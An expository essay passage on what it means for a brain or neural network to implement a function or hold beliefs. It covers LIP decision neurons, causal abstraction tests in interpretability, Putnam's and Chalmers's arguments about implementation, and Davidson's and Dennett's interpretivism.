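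In 2015 Kenneth Latimer, Jonathan Pillow and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the spikes recorded from single LIP neurons on individual trials. In one model the neuron's underlying firing rate drifts towards a bound, and in the other it makes a single step up or down. The stepping model was better for roughly three-quarters of the neurons that distinguished between the choices. The timing and direction of the inferred steps were also more informative about the monkey's choice than spike counts were.

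Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, objected that this result depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that stepping explained the existing data less well. Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied in their *Response to Comment* that these points did not bear on their findings. In a later exchange, Pillow and colleagues repeated that steps better described a substantial fraction of neurons recorded in two different studies. Such comparisons need careful interpretation, though. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* (2021) applied the same kind of classification to a different signal and found about half ramps and half steps, although three other lines of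 evidence pointed to ramps.

Even if most single neurons in LIP do step, the population could still hold a running total. If a hundred neurons each jump at a different time, the number that have jumped rises gradually, and that number could serve as the total even though no single neuron represents it. The population would then occupy the role. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*, a 2022 modelling study, makes the same observation about stepping neurons and ramping populations. For a long time nobody could check for a population total on single decisions, because LIP neurons that respond to the same place are scattered through the area and experimenters couldn't record enough at once.

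New probes can record from hundreds of LIP neurons at once. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) reports that such recordings reveal a single quantity that closely follows drift-diffusion within one trial and predicts the monkey's choice and reaction time on that trial. This is much better evidence for a running total than a ramp in activity averaged across trials.

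It still doesn't show that the monkey needs LIP to decide. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues used a drug to silence LIP temporarily in monkeys doing the motion task, and found no measurable effect on how well they judged the motion. Silencing the middle temporal area, which responds to visual motion, made their performance much worse. The LIP injections were strong enough to affect the monkeys' choices in another task, where they could look at whichever target they liked. In 2022 Danique Jeurissen and colleagues in Shadlen's group silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys and did find biased decisions, but the bias faded while the neurons were still silent. They concluded that other areas had taken over. This would explain why Katz's monkeys did so well, but it also means that LIP is at most one of several possible occupants of the role.

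A clear effect of silencing LIP wouldn't settle whether evidence is accumulated there either. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* (2022) points out that LIP could contribute to the behaviour but receive the total from another area. The study therefore looks in LIP for the stages of computation that must precede accumulation, and concludes that accumulation occurs there.

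So and colleagues also separated the timing of a decision from its content. Their two monkeys first looked at a neutral target to show when they had decided, and later looked at one of two other targets to show what they had decided. The researchers recorded 3,566 LIP neurons over 31 sessions and trained one decoder to predict the timing of the first eye movement and another to predict the choice. A single drift-diffusion model accounted well for both the timing and the choices. However, the two decoders relied on directions of neural activity that were almost exactly at right angles (a similarity of 0.014 in one monkey and 0.017 in the other, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). Of the neurons that contributed to either decoder, only 14 per cent in one monkey and 27 per cent in the other contributed to both, about the overlap expected by chance. The two signals were not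 independent, though, because from 200 to 300 milliseconds after the motion began, fluctuations in the "what" signal increasingly predicted later fluctuations in the "when" signal.

In the standard task, one eye movement reports both things, so a researcher would have seen one signal and might have taken it for *the* accumulator. When the monkeys had to report their decisions differently, the function defined from behaviour stayed the same but its neural basis changed. This is easier to accept if neural activity implements evidence accumulation than if evidence accumulation is strictly identical to one kind of LIP activity.

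### A processor whose functions are known

In LIP, nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. The study simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and early Atari game consoles. The three behaviours it examined were starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

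One method was to destroy transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped just one game when destroyed. By the usual reasoning, a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong would be a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and starting up Donkey Kong happens to depend on some of these in a way that starting up the other games doesn't.

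They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as physiologists test what a neuron responds to. They found a few with strong, tidy responses, although they knew that none of these transistors had anything directly to do with brightness.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, and a single neuron may matter more or less than a single transistor. But their lesions failed for a reason that also applies to brains. The experiment found real causes but described them in terms of games, when the parts perform arithmetic and storage. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. They also think that someone who already understood binary numbers might be able to find an adder by looking for one. An experimenter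 therefore needs to know which function to look for before damaging any parts.

### Causal abstraction

For artificial networks, researchers have an exact test of whether a mechanism implements a given algorithm, called *causal abstraction*. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2021. The test requires an algorithm with named variables and an *alignment map* that matches internal states of the network to those variables.

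An algorithm for adding three numbers first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. For a *base* input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For a *source* input (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. Replacing S in the base run with its value from the source run changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If a network implements this algorithm, then copying the activations that match S from its source run into its base run must also make it output 12. This is activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the exact output. A lesion can show only that something went wrong, whereas this test requires a specific answer that is wrong for both original inputs.

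A small network shows what the alignment map does. It has two hidden units and a single output:

- First unit: a + b + 3c
- Second unit: a + b − c
- Output: half the first unit plus half the second

For the base input the units hold 12 and 0, so the output is 6. For the source input they hold 27 and 3, so the output is 15. S is not either unit but a quarter of the first plus three-quarters of the second, and c is a quarter of the difference between them. If S changes from 3 to 9 and c stays at 3, the algorithm requires an output of 12. Copying only the first unit from the source gives 13.5, and copying only the second gives 7.5. To change S to 9 without changing c, we have to raise both units by 6, to 18 and 6, which gives the required 12. S is a direction in activation space here, and it has a precise effect of its own even though no unit is reserved for it. Egan had made this kind of claim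 about beliefs.

One correct answer proves little, however, because the rival algorithm, which computes T = b + c and then adds a, also gives 12 on the same two inputs: the source value of T is 11, and 1 + 11 = 12. If the source input is (4, 5, 9) instead, the first algorithm still gives 9 + 3 = 12, while the second gives 1 + 14 = 15. The little network can't be running the second algorithm, because its hidden units never hold b separately from a.

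Let A(b, s) be the algorithm's output on base input b when its internal variable S is set to the value it has on source input s. Let N(b, s) be the network's output on b when the activations matched to S are set to the values they have on s. The network implements the algorithm under a given alignment map if N(b, s) = A(b, s) for all b and s, and if the same holds for the algorithm's other internal variables. In practice, researchers test a sample of input pairs and report how often the two outputs agree.

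This gives "implements" an exact meaning, but always relative to an algorithm and a map. If researchers may use any map, however complicated, the test becomes trivial. The test also can't show which algorithm to try, just as the lesions couldn't show Jonas and Kording that they should look for adders.

### A definition of belief

Applying the recipe to belief first requires a description of belief's role that is detailed enough to predict what should happen when an experimenter changes the state that supposedly fills it. Wald's sequential analysis provides such a description for evidence accumulation, but nobody has written one for belief.

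Functionalists disagree about where the definition of a mental state such as belief should come from. *Analytic functionalists*, such as Lewis, take it from common knowledge. Critics usually object that common knowledge includes too little detail, so systems without minds might satisfy the definition. The philosopher Ned Block's example was the economy of Bolivia. *Psychofunctionalists* take the definition from experimental psychology, which makes finer distinctions. But then creatures whose psychology differs from ours in its details might not count as having beliefs. And if psychologists' findings depart too far from what people ordinarily mean by "belief", their theory may no longer be about belief.

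The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists some gaps that a definition would have to fill. If a man sincerely says that the ice is safe but refuses to step onto it, philosophers disagree about whether his words or his actions should count for more. They also disagree about whether outright belief or a degree of confidence guides action. A definition would also have to specify what makes a belief a belief about *rain*. One answer is that it relates to the person's other beliefs and desires as the proposition "it will rain" relates to other propositions. But many philosophers think that content also depends on the person's surroundings. If so, a neuroscientist could know everything about the inside of a person's head and still not know what the person believes.

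A researcher could make these choices for a particular experiment. She could stipulate, for instance, that a state counts as the belief that it will rain only if forecasts change it, it affects both what the person says and what they do, and it leads to different actions when their desires are different. She needs to make the choices before she sees which states a brain or a network contains, because afterwards she can always pick a definition that one of them happens to satisfy.

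## Why a successful mapping can prove little

A researcher who is free to choose the alignment map after looking inside a system can often find one that makes the system pass the test. Philosophers debated this problem, using rocks and walls as examples, long before anyone tested neural networks for causal abstraction.

### The rock and the wall

Putnam, who had proposed functionalism, later turned against it. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical system implements every *finite automaton*, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof, which goes roughly like this:

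1. A system implements an automaton over a period if some map from its physical states to the automaton's states makes its history follow the automaton's rules, with each state causing the next.
2. An ordinary system is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it.
3. The map may group any physical states together and count them as one state.
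4. So for any system and any automaton, there is a map that works.

A traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green, changing once a minute. A rock lies beside it from 12:00 to 12:06. The rock is in condition r1 during the first minute, r2 during the second, and so on. If "r1 or r4" counts as green, "r2 or r5" as amber and "r3 or r6" as red, the rock goes through green, amber, red, green, amber, red. By Putnam's standard, it has implemented the traffic light's automaton. With a longer list of conditions, it could implement whatever automaton a functionalist thinks is enough for a mind.

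John Searle similarly argued in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar, and that computation exists only relative to an observer.

Chalmers rejects the first premise, because a system has to do more than go through the right sequence once to implement an automaton. Any state that counts as green *would* have to lead to one that counts as amber, however the system got there. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:01, it might have ended up in a condition that the map doesn't cover. The rock matched one run of the automaton, which Chalmers calls a trace. One could also object that "r1 or r4" is no more a real state of the rock than "silver or paper or shells" is a physical kind, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

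### What would have happened otherwise

This objection rules out the rock, but not a counter that goes up by one every minute whatever happens around it. If 1, 4, 7 and so on count as green, 2, 5, 8 as amber and 3, 6, 9 as red, the counter reliably goes from green to amber to red. Chalmers proves that any system with such a counter, plus a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, implements every automaton that takes no input. The dial provides spare states for any part of the automaton that a given run doesn't reach. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person without being able to do anything else.

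If the traffic light also has a button for pedestrians, green turns amber only if someone has pressed the button during the last minute. Amber still turns red and red still turns green. If someone presses the button in the first minute, the light turns amber as the counter reaches 2. Without the press, the light would have stayed green, but the counter would still have reached 2. Whichever colour the map assigns to 2 is therefore wrong in one of these cases, so the counter doesn't implement this automaton. The rock and Searle's wall fail for the same reason. The wall would almost certainly not go into the right states if somebody typed different words.

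A system can meet even this condition just by recording its inputs. Suppose a pen writes P on a paper tape for every minute with a press and N for every minute without one. After one minute the tape reads P or N, and the map can count P as amber and N as green. After two minutes, NN is green, NP is amber, and PN and PP are both red. Anyone can extend the map to longer tapes by starting at green and applying the traffic light's rules to each letter in turn. The tape then satisfies every condition about what would have happened, for every possible sequence of presses, even though the rules are applied only in constructing the map.

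In a stranger example, Chalmers compares two machines. The first outputs zero whatever number it receives. The second works out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a memory for its inputs, it implements the second by this standard.

Chalmers's solution is to require the automaton's states to have components, each in its own physical region. Suppose a traffic controller stores the current colour in one part and the number of waiting cars in another, and what each part does next depends on both. An experimenter could combine the colour from one occasion with the number of cars from another, and the controller would have to respond correctly to every combination. The tape fails this test because nobody can change its "colour" without rewriting the record that also determines everything else.

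Chalmers admits that one trick still works. If every part stores a copy of what all the parts held a moment ago, each part contains enough information for a mapping to assign it whatever state the computation requires. With three parts, though, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. No such system could exist, but he thinks a good definition would exclude it anyway. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves open how to define "uniform".

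Bishop (2002) replies in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited time, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton running a program. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, and Chalmers could accept it, since he holds that implementing an automaton takes more than matching a trace. They disagree about whether a system's mental states can depend on what it would have done in situations that never arose. Interpretability researchers can leave that question aside because they can create those situations.

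A strict definition of implementation can answer Searle by preventing a rock from implementing everything, but still leave more than one correct answer about which automaton a brain implements. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement several automata and that observers choose which to talk about, but he insists that each description is objectively true or false. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a single system to implement several different complex automata at once.

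### The same trick in neural networks

Chalmers suspected that his rule about separate regions was too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves its values around. The rule would also exclude the small adding network described earlier, which stores the sum of a and b across both hidden units. Neural network researchers therefore allow a variable to spread over many units. They then have to decide how complicated a map they can use to recover it.

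Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm passes the causal abstraction test on any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
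4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place and leave at least one unit spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

Under the second assumption, each layer's activations identify the input, so a map can compute from them the value that any algorithm's variable would have. The third assumption lets the map handle interventions. When an experimenter combines a variable's value from one input with the rest of the activations from another, the map can translate the combination into some pattern that produces the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that the second almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, if the numbers have unlimited precision.

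The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. To see whether they could find one, Sutter and colleagues trained a second neural network to serve as the map, and measured how often the original network's output matched the algorithm's after an intervention. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to output "true" if the items matched within both pairs or within neither, and "false" otherwise. With linear maps, the scores for the two most natural algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer. With the more flexible neural-network map, they were close to perfect in every layer. That map also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50 per cent.

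They also tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. A model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the flexible map reached 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. The untrained models fail the task and so violate the fifth assumption, which shows that the trick also works in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

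An untrained model hasn't learned anything about who gives mangoes to whom, but the map was trained on a million interventions, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn the task itself.

Even the flexible map failed for an algorithm that simply stores the first of the four items, scoring around 50 per cent. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on just 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 per cent on those examples, which suggests that it could memorise a short list but had too little capacity for the map that exists according to the theorem.

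### Two algorithms in one network

The adding network shows that linear maps don't always single out one algorithm either. With hidden units that hold a + b + 3c and a + b − c, it passed the test for S = a + b but not for T = b + c. No map could make it pass for T, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give activations of 12 and 0, but T is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. The network violates the second assumption.

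Suppose we add a third hidden unit that copies a and has a weight of zero in the output, so it never affects an answer. T is now half the first unit plus half the second, minus the third. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 12, 0 and 1, and T is 5. The source input (4, 5, 9) has a T of 14, so the algorithm requires an output of 1 + 14 = 15. To raise T by 9 without changing a or c, we add 9 to each of the first two units, which gives 21, 9 and 1. The output is then half of 21 plus half of 9, or 15. This works for every pair of inputs, so by adding a unit that has no effect on the output, we have made a network that still passes the test for S and also passes the test for a second algorithm.

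The problem extends beyond one contrived example. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. One common strategy is to look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, and then work out what it computes. Several circuits could do this in the same network, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers started from an algorithm instead, as causal abstraction does, several algorithms could be mapped onto the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of activation space.

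Some of these explanations may be compatible, as when one describes a process in more detail than another. But an algorithm that begins with a + b is incompatible with one that begins with b + c, because their steps are in a different order, and both pass the test.

### Which maps to allow

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which read a variable off as a weighted sum of activations. There is some support for this restriction in how networks compute. Each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so the next layer can directly use any variable that a linear map can find. In the model with 410 million weights, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't justify the intuition formally.

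They also tried a case where they knew the right answer. Let P, Q and R each be the statement that a certain pair of items match. Then "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is true in the same cases as "Q and (P or R)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. When they trained a network to use the first formula, linear maps gave that formula a perfect score in the second layer and gave the second formula only about 75 per cent. When they trained a network to use the second formula, the first scored about 65 per cent. With flexible maps, the difference vanished or nearly vanished. This is encouraging for linear maps, but the training had forced each network to keep the intermediate steps in particular units, where a linear map can easily find them. Ordinary training doesn't do this, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode some variables in more complicated ways,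 such as arranging the days of the week in a circle.

Researchers could instead prefer the simplest map that works, whether or not it is linear. As the same model trained, maps with only one or two layers also began to score perfectly, which looks like a real change in the model. But if a simple map scores 90 per cent and a complicated one 100, nothing in the network determines whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra complexity. Researchers who use probes have had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be allowed to be, and according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled it.

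A map that has merely memorised its examples should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues' main experiments tested maps on new sentences, but these could contain familiar names. When they used entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model, however complicated they made it. For the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and the linear map fairly well. Whether a map works on new names depends mostly on the network, but researchers still choose what counts as new, which could mean other names, other kinds of sentence or another language. Generalisation also can't be enough by itself, because the map for the paper tape works on every sequence of presses that anyone could produce.

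Nothing in the tape responds to its supposed colours. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, argues that a physical system computes only if a mechanism in it manipulates representations and is sensitive only to the properties that do the representing. This criterion would exclude the tape. In a digital computer, voltages represent numbers, so changing the voltages can be part of a computation, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer can't. Maley gives the example of a moth whose neurons fire faster as a bat's calls get louder. Other neurons respond to the firing rate, and the moth steers away or, if the bat is close, dives erratically.

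The same idea counts against the algorithm that begins with b + c. Researchers can find T only by reading the third unit, which nothing else in the network reads. The unit's lack of effect is a fact about the network, but researchers have to decide that it matters. If the unit had a tiny effect, they would also have to decide how much effect is enough. They can't just require that changing a variable changes the output as predicted, because the flexible map met that requirement in untrained models. Maley also acknowledges that researchers disagree about what counts as a representation.

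A more general dispute is whether a network has one correct explanation at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. For them, a faithful explanation must match the network's activations layer by layer as well as its outputs. This is stricter than comparing outputs alone, but checking the match requires already having a map between steps in the explanation and patterns of activations.

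In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. They point out that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components, find more or fewer components depending on the experimenter's settings. They also argue that controlling a model's outputs may require a different division from detecting deception. They are probably right about levels of detail, since a biologist can correctly describe both a cell and its molecules. But it doesn't follow that a researcher's goals could make the paper tape a traffic controller.

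Researchers therefore need a standard for which maps to admit before they can say that a network implements an algorithm. The activations and weights determine only part of that standard, and the rest is interpretation. Some maps are still better than others, because once researchers have fixed a standard, they can't choose whether the network meets it. The untrained language model failed on unfamiliar names, and the adding network with two hidden units fails the test for b + c under any map.

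## Interpretation of a whole system as a believer

People ascribe beliefs to one another without looking inside anyone's head. They ascribe the beliefs that would make sense of what a person says and does. According to *interpretivism*, a system believes that it will rain if ascribing that belief to it makes the best sense of its behaviour. On this view, the woman at the door expects rain because that belief fits the rest of what she says and does, whatever her neurons are like.

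Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett did the most to develop this view, and both drew on W. V. Quine's work on how a linguist could translate a completely unknown language.

### Radical interpretation

Suppose a linguist who knows no German watches a man look out of his window and say "Es regnet". She could work out what his words mean if she knew he was expressing the belief that it is raining, or work out what he believes if she knew what the words mean, but she knows neither. Davidson called her task *radical interpretation*. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that he solves this problem by holding one of the two factors fixed while working out the other.

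The linguist can often tell that the man holds a sentence true before she knows what it means, for instance because he nods when she repeats it. Davidson's evidence, according to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, is which sentences a speaker holds true, or prefers to be true, and in what circumstances. She might then proceed like this:

1. She notes that the man accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and rejects it when it is dry.
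2. She assumes that he is mostly right about what is in front of him. This holds belief steady.
3. She infers, for the time being, that "Es regnet" is true when he says it if and only if it is raining near him.
4. She does the same with other sentences, looks for words that recur, and builds a theory that covers sentences she hasn't heard yet.
5. She revises the theory wherever it makes him say or do absurd things.

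One dry morning the man says "Es regnet". The linguist could decide that she had the meaning wrong, or that he has mistaken a neighbour's sprinkler for rain. If he takes an umbrella, steps outside, sees the sprinkler and laughs, the second explanation makes better sense of his behaviour as a whole.

The assumption in step 2 is part of what Davidson called the *principle of charity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into a principle of coherence, which requires an interpreter to find a speaker's beliefs largely consistent, and a principle of correspondence, which requires her to find them largely true. She has to judge consistency and truth by her own standards. Davidson thought charity was necessary for interpretation. A speaker can be wrong about whether it is raining only if he is right about much else, such as that rain is water and falls from the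 sky. If she took him to be wrong about all of that too, nothing would make his mistake one about rain.

Charity goes with *holism*, the view that a person can have an attitude only as part of a network of others. Behaviourist definitions of belief failed because they left out this network, and Davidson argues in *Mental Events* (1970) that they cannot be repaired. If we define believing that there is life on Mars as answering "Yes" when asked whether there is, we must add that the person understands English and answers on purpose, and each such repair introduces another mental condition.

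### The argument against strict laws

Davidson used charity and holism to argue that the reductionist's bridge laws could never be strict, meaning precise and without exceptions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a particular belief only as part of a pattern of attitudes.
2. An interpreter has to ascribe a pattern that makes the person largely rational, and has to revise earlier ascriptions if new evidence makes another pattern more reasonable.
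3. Physicists explain physical changes by other physical conditions and by laws. Whether the result is rational plays no part.
4. A strict law connecting brain state N1 with the belief that it will rain would settle, from N1 alone, that a woman has the belief, however badly it fitted everything else about her.
5. Anyone who let the law settle the matter would have stopped using the concept of belief described in the first two steps.
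6. So there are no strict laws connecting beliefs with brain states.

Suppose neuroscientists have found N1 in everybody who expected rain. One morning they find it in a woman who hangs out her washing, plans a picnic and sincerely says that the day will stay dry. On Davidson's view, what she says and does counts for more than N1 in determining what she believes, so the link between N1 and expecting rain holds only roughly. He accepted rough generalisations, which people need in order to explain one another at all. He also allowed that some physical description might happen to fit all and only the people with a certain belief, but we would have no good reason to trust it beyond the cases we had checked.

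Davidson compares rationality with the principle that if rod A is longer than rod B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. A physicist who measured C as longer than A couldn't assign the rods any lengths, so she would sooner suspect her ruler, or suspect that the rods had bent, than give up the principle. Similarly, an interpreter treats gross inconsistency as a sign that she has misunderstood.

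The comparison also exposes a weakness, since lengths depend on one another too and still appear in strict laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* notes that Davidson came to acknowledge this about measurement in general. Holism therefore can't be enough, and the argument has to rest on the difference between rational and physical standards. Philosophers have developed this argument in several ways. Jaegwon Kim's version starts from the rational connection that someone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, also believes q. This connection is supposed to be necessary because it follows from what belief is. If strict laws tied each of these beliefs to a brain state, a law about brains would explain the connection. But the laws about brains could have been different, so a necessary connection would depend on a contingent law.

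Davidson didn't think rational connections always hold, however, since people often miss what follows from their beliefs. William Child instead stressed that generalisations about people hold only for the most part and need a lot of context. But according to the encyclopedia, the same is true of "a match lights when someone strikes it", and physicists can still make that generalisation precise.

Davidson said that nothing he could offer on this point "deserves to be called a proof". A reductionist can accept that interpreters use rational standards to find out what someone believes, but deny that these standards determine what she believes. Similarly, doctors once diagnosed measles by its rash, but later gave more weight to the presence of the virus. The argument works only for someone who already thinks that fitting into a rational pattern makes a state a belief, rather than just being evidence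 that it is one. It therefore spells out what follows from interpretivism more than it supports interpretivism.

### Anomalous monism

It would be natural to conclude from the lack of laws that the mind isn't physical. Davidson argued for the opposite:

1. Some mental events cause physical events. A woman's decision to take her umbrella causes her arm to move.
2. If one event causes another, some strict law covers them both.
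3. No strict law describes events in mental terms.
4. So the law covering the decision and the movement must describe the decision in other terms. Only physics promises a complete system of strict laws, so these terms must be physical.
5. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so the decision is a physical event.

Davidson called this position *anomalous monism*. It is monism because every event is physical, and anomalous because no strict laws govern mental events under their mental descriptions. Each decision is identical to a physical event, but decisions as a kind needn't correspond to any physical kind. Someone could know the whole physical history of the world and still be unable to explain a single decision as a decision. The second premise is the most open to doubt, and Davidson assumed it in 1970 without arguing for it.

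### Three stances

Dennett started from prediction instead of translation. One of his examples is the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is either on or off. A square will be on at the next tick if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, will stay as it is if exactly two are, and will otherwise be off. Under this rule alone, a pattern of five "on" squares called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Mathematicians have proved that such patterns could make up a general-purpose computer, and in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) imagines one that plays chess, built on a grid of some ten trillion squares.

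An observer could predict this system in three ways. From the *physical stance*, she applies the rule to every square at every tick, which is always accurate but takes an enormous amount of work. From the *design stance*, she treats the system as a computer running a program and assumes that it works as designed. This is much quicker, but her prediction could fail if a stray glider breaks the machine. From the *intentional stance*, she treats it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, and predicts that it will make the best move. She may be able to do this in her head, but she will be wrong whenever the program plays badly.

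People use the intentional stance on one another. To predict the woman with the umbrella, we work out what she ought to believe given the forecast she heard, what she ought to want, and what a rational person with those beliefs and desires would do. If someone throws a brick at her, we expect her to duck, and we don't have to trace the light from the brick to her eye or the signals from her eye to her muscles.

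### Patterns in 900 dots

The success of such predictions needs an explanation. Jerry Fodor thought that something in the brain must correspond to each belief, much like a sentence in an inner language. Dennett thought a real pattern in what people do is enough, and he used a picture made of dots to explain what he meant by "real".

The picture has ten rows of 90 dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Someone can send it as a *bit map*, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits, or send the rule for the bars in a few dozen bits. If a computer has flipped some of the dots at random, a sender who uses the rule must add a list of exceptions.

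At 1 per cent noise there are about nine exceptions. A number between 1 and 900 takes ten bits, so listing the positions takes about 90 bits. At 25 per cent there are about 225 exceptions, and this simple list takes 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. A better code exists, though. Information theorists have shown that if a proportion p of the dots are exceptions, the best code needs on average

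H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per dot. For p = 0.01 this is about 0.066 + 0.014, or 0.081 bits, which for 900 dots comes to 73. These are the results for the noise levels in Dennett's pictures:

| Dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Saving on 900 bits, before adding the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

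Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". In his example of black bars obscured by random noise, the bars are gone at 50 per cent noise, and mentioning them only makes the description longer.

This standard is harder to meet than it may seem. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures but fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ messages shorter than 890 bits, so any one code can shorten fewer than one picture in a thousand by more than ten bits. Even an inventive person cannot find a sizeable pattern in most pictures. When the standard is applied to a person, her actions are the data, her beliefs and desires are the short description, and her surprising actions are the noise.

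### Two interpreters

Dennett's characters Jones and Brown look at the picture with 33 per cent noise. Jones sees bars with a lot of noise, while Brown finds a complicated regularity in what Jones calls noise and gets only 5 per cent of the dots wrong. Suppose Jones's rule takes 30 bits to state and Brown's takes 620. With its exceptions, Jones's description takes 30 + 823 = 853 bits, and Brown's takes 620 + 258 = 878. Both are shorter than 900 bits, so both patterns are real. If they bet on further dots at suitable odds, both will make money. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones can place his bets faster. Which pattern is better to use depends on how much mistakes matter compared with effort.

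Jones and Brown can both be right about the dots because "bars with 33 per cent noise" and Brown's rule with 5 per cent noise are both true of the same picture. It is harder to see how they could both be right about a person. Suppose they each make 100 predictions about a woman called Ella, using different accounts of what she believes and wants. They agree 84 times, and are right in 80 of those cases and wrong in four. They disagree in the other 16, including one case where Brown says that Ella intends to kill herself and Jones says that she doesn't. Each is right in eight of the 16, though nothing indicates in advance which of them will be right in any given case, so each is right 88 times in total.

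Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about whether Jones's or Brown's account gives Ella's real beliefs. Even if Ella does kill herself, Jones can treat this as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Jones and Brown make different predictions, which is a problem for Davidson's view that such differences are as harmless as describing the same weather as 0 degrees Celsius or 32 degrees Fahrenheit. Switching temperature scales doesn't change any prediction.

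Dennett is right that equal scores wouldn't tell us which account to prefer. But he admits that someone who examined Ella closely just before the act would find evidence for Brown's account, and might have found it earlier with enough detail. He replies that this examiner would then have left the intentional stance. An interpreter who cares whether Ella is in danger, though, has no reason to stay in it. Even if both men have found a real pattern, something else about Ella might settle their disagreement.

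### Thermostats

We could predict very accurately when a thermostat will turn on the heating by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. If accurate prediction of this kind is enough for belief, then thermostats have beliefs.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider whether some AI systems have beliefs, and take from Child a distinction between two kinds of interpretivism. *Pure interpretivism* holds that a system has certain beliefs if someone could interpret it as having them. *Supplemented interpretivism* adds further conditions. They read Dennett as adding one, that talk of beliefs has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermostat fails this test because the rule "on below 19 degrees, off above 21" already predicts everything it does, so attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't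 improve the explanation.

If "better" meant "easier for us", the woman with the umbrella would no longer count as a believer to someone clever enough to calculate the movements of her atoms. Dennett can avoid this problem by counting the bits each description takes, because the pattern in her behaviour exists whether or not an observer needs it.

Davidson would also have denied that a thermostat has beliefs, but for a different reason. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he held that only a creature with the concept of error has any thoughts. A thermostat that misreads the temperature is wrong only by our standards. Davidson's condition is much more demanding than Dennett's and would seem to exclude many animals too.

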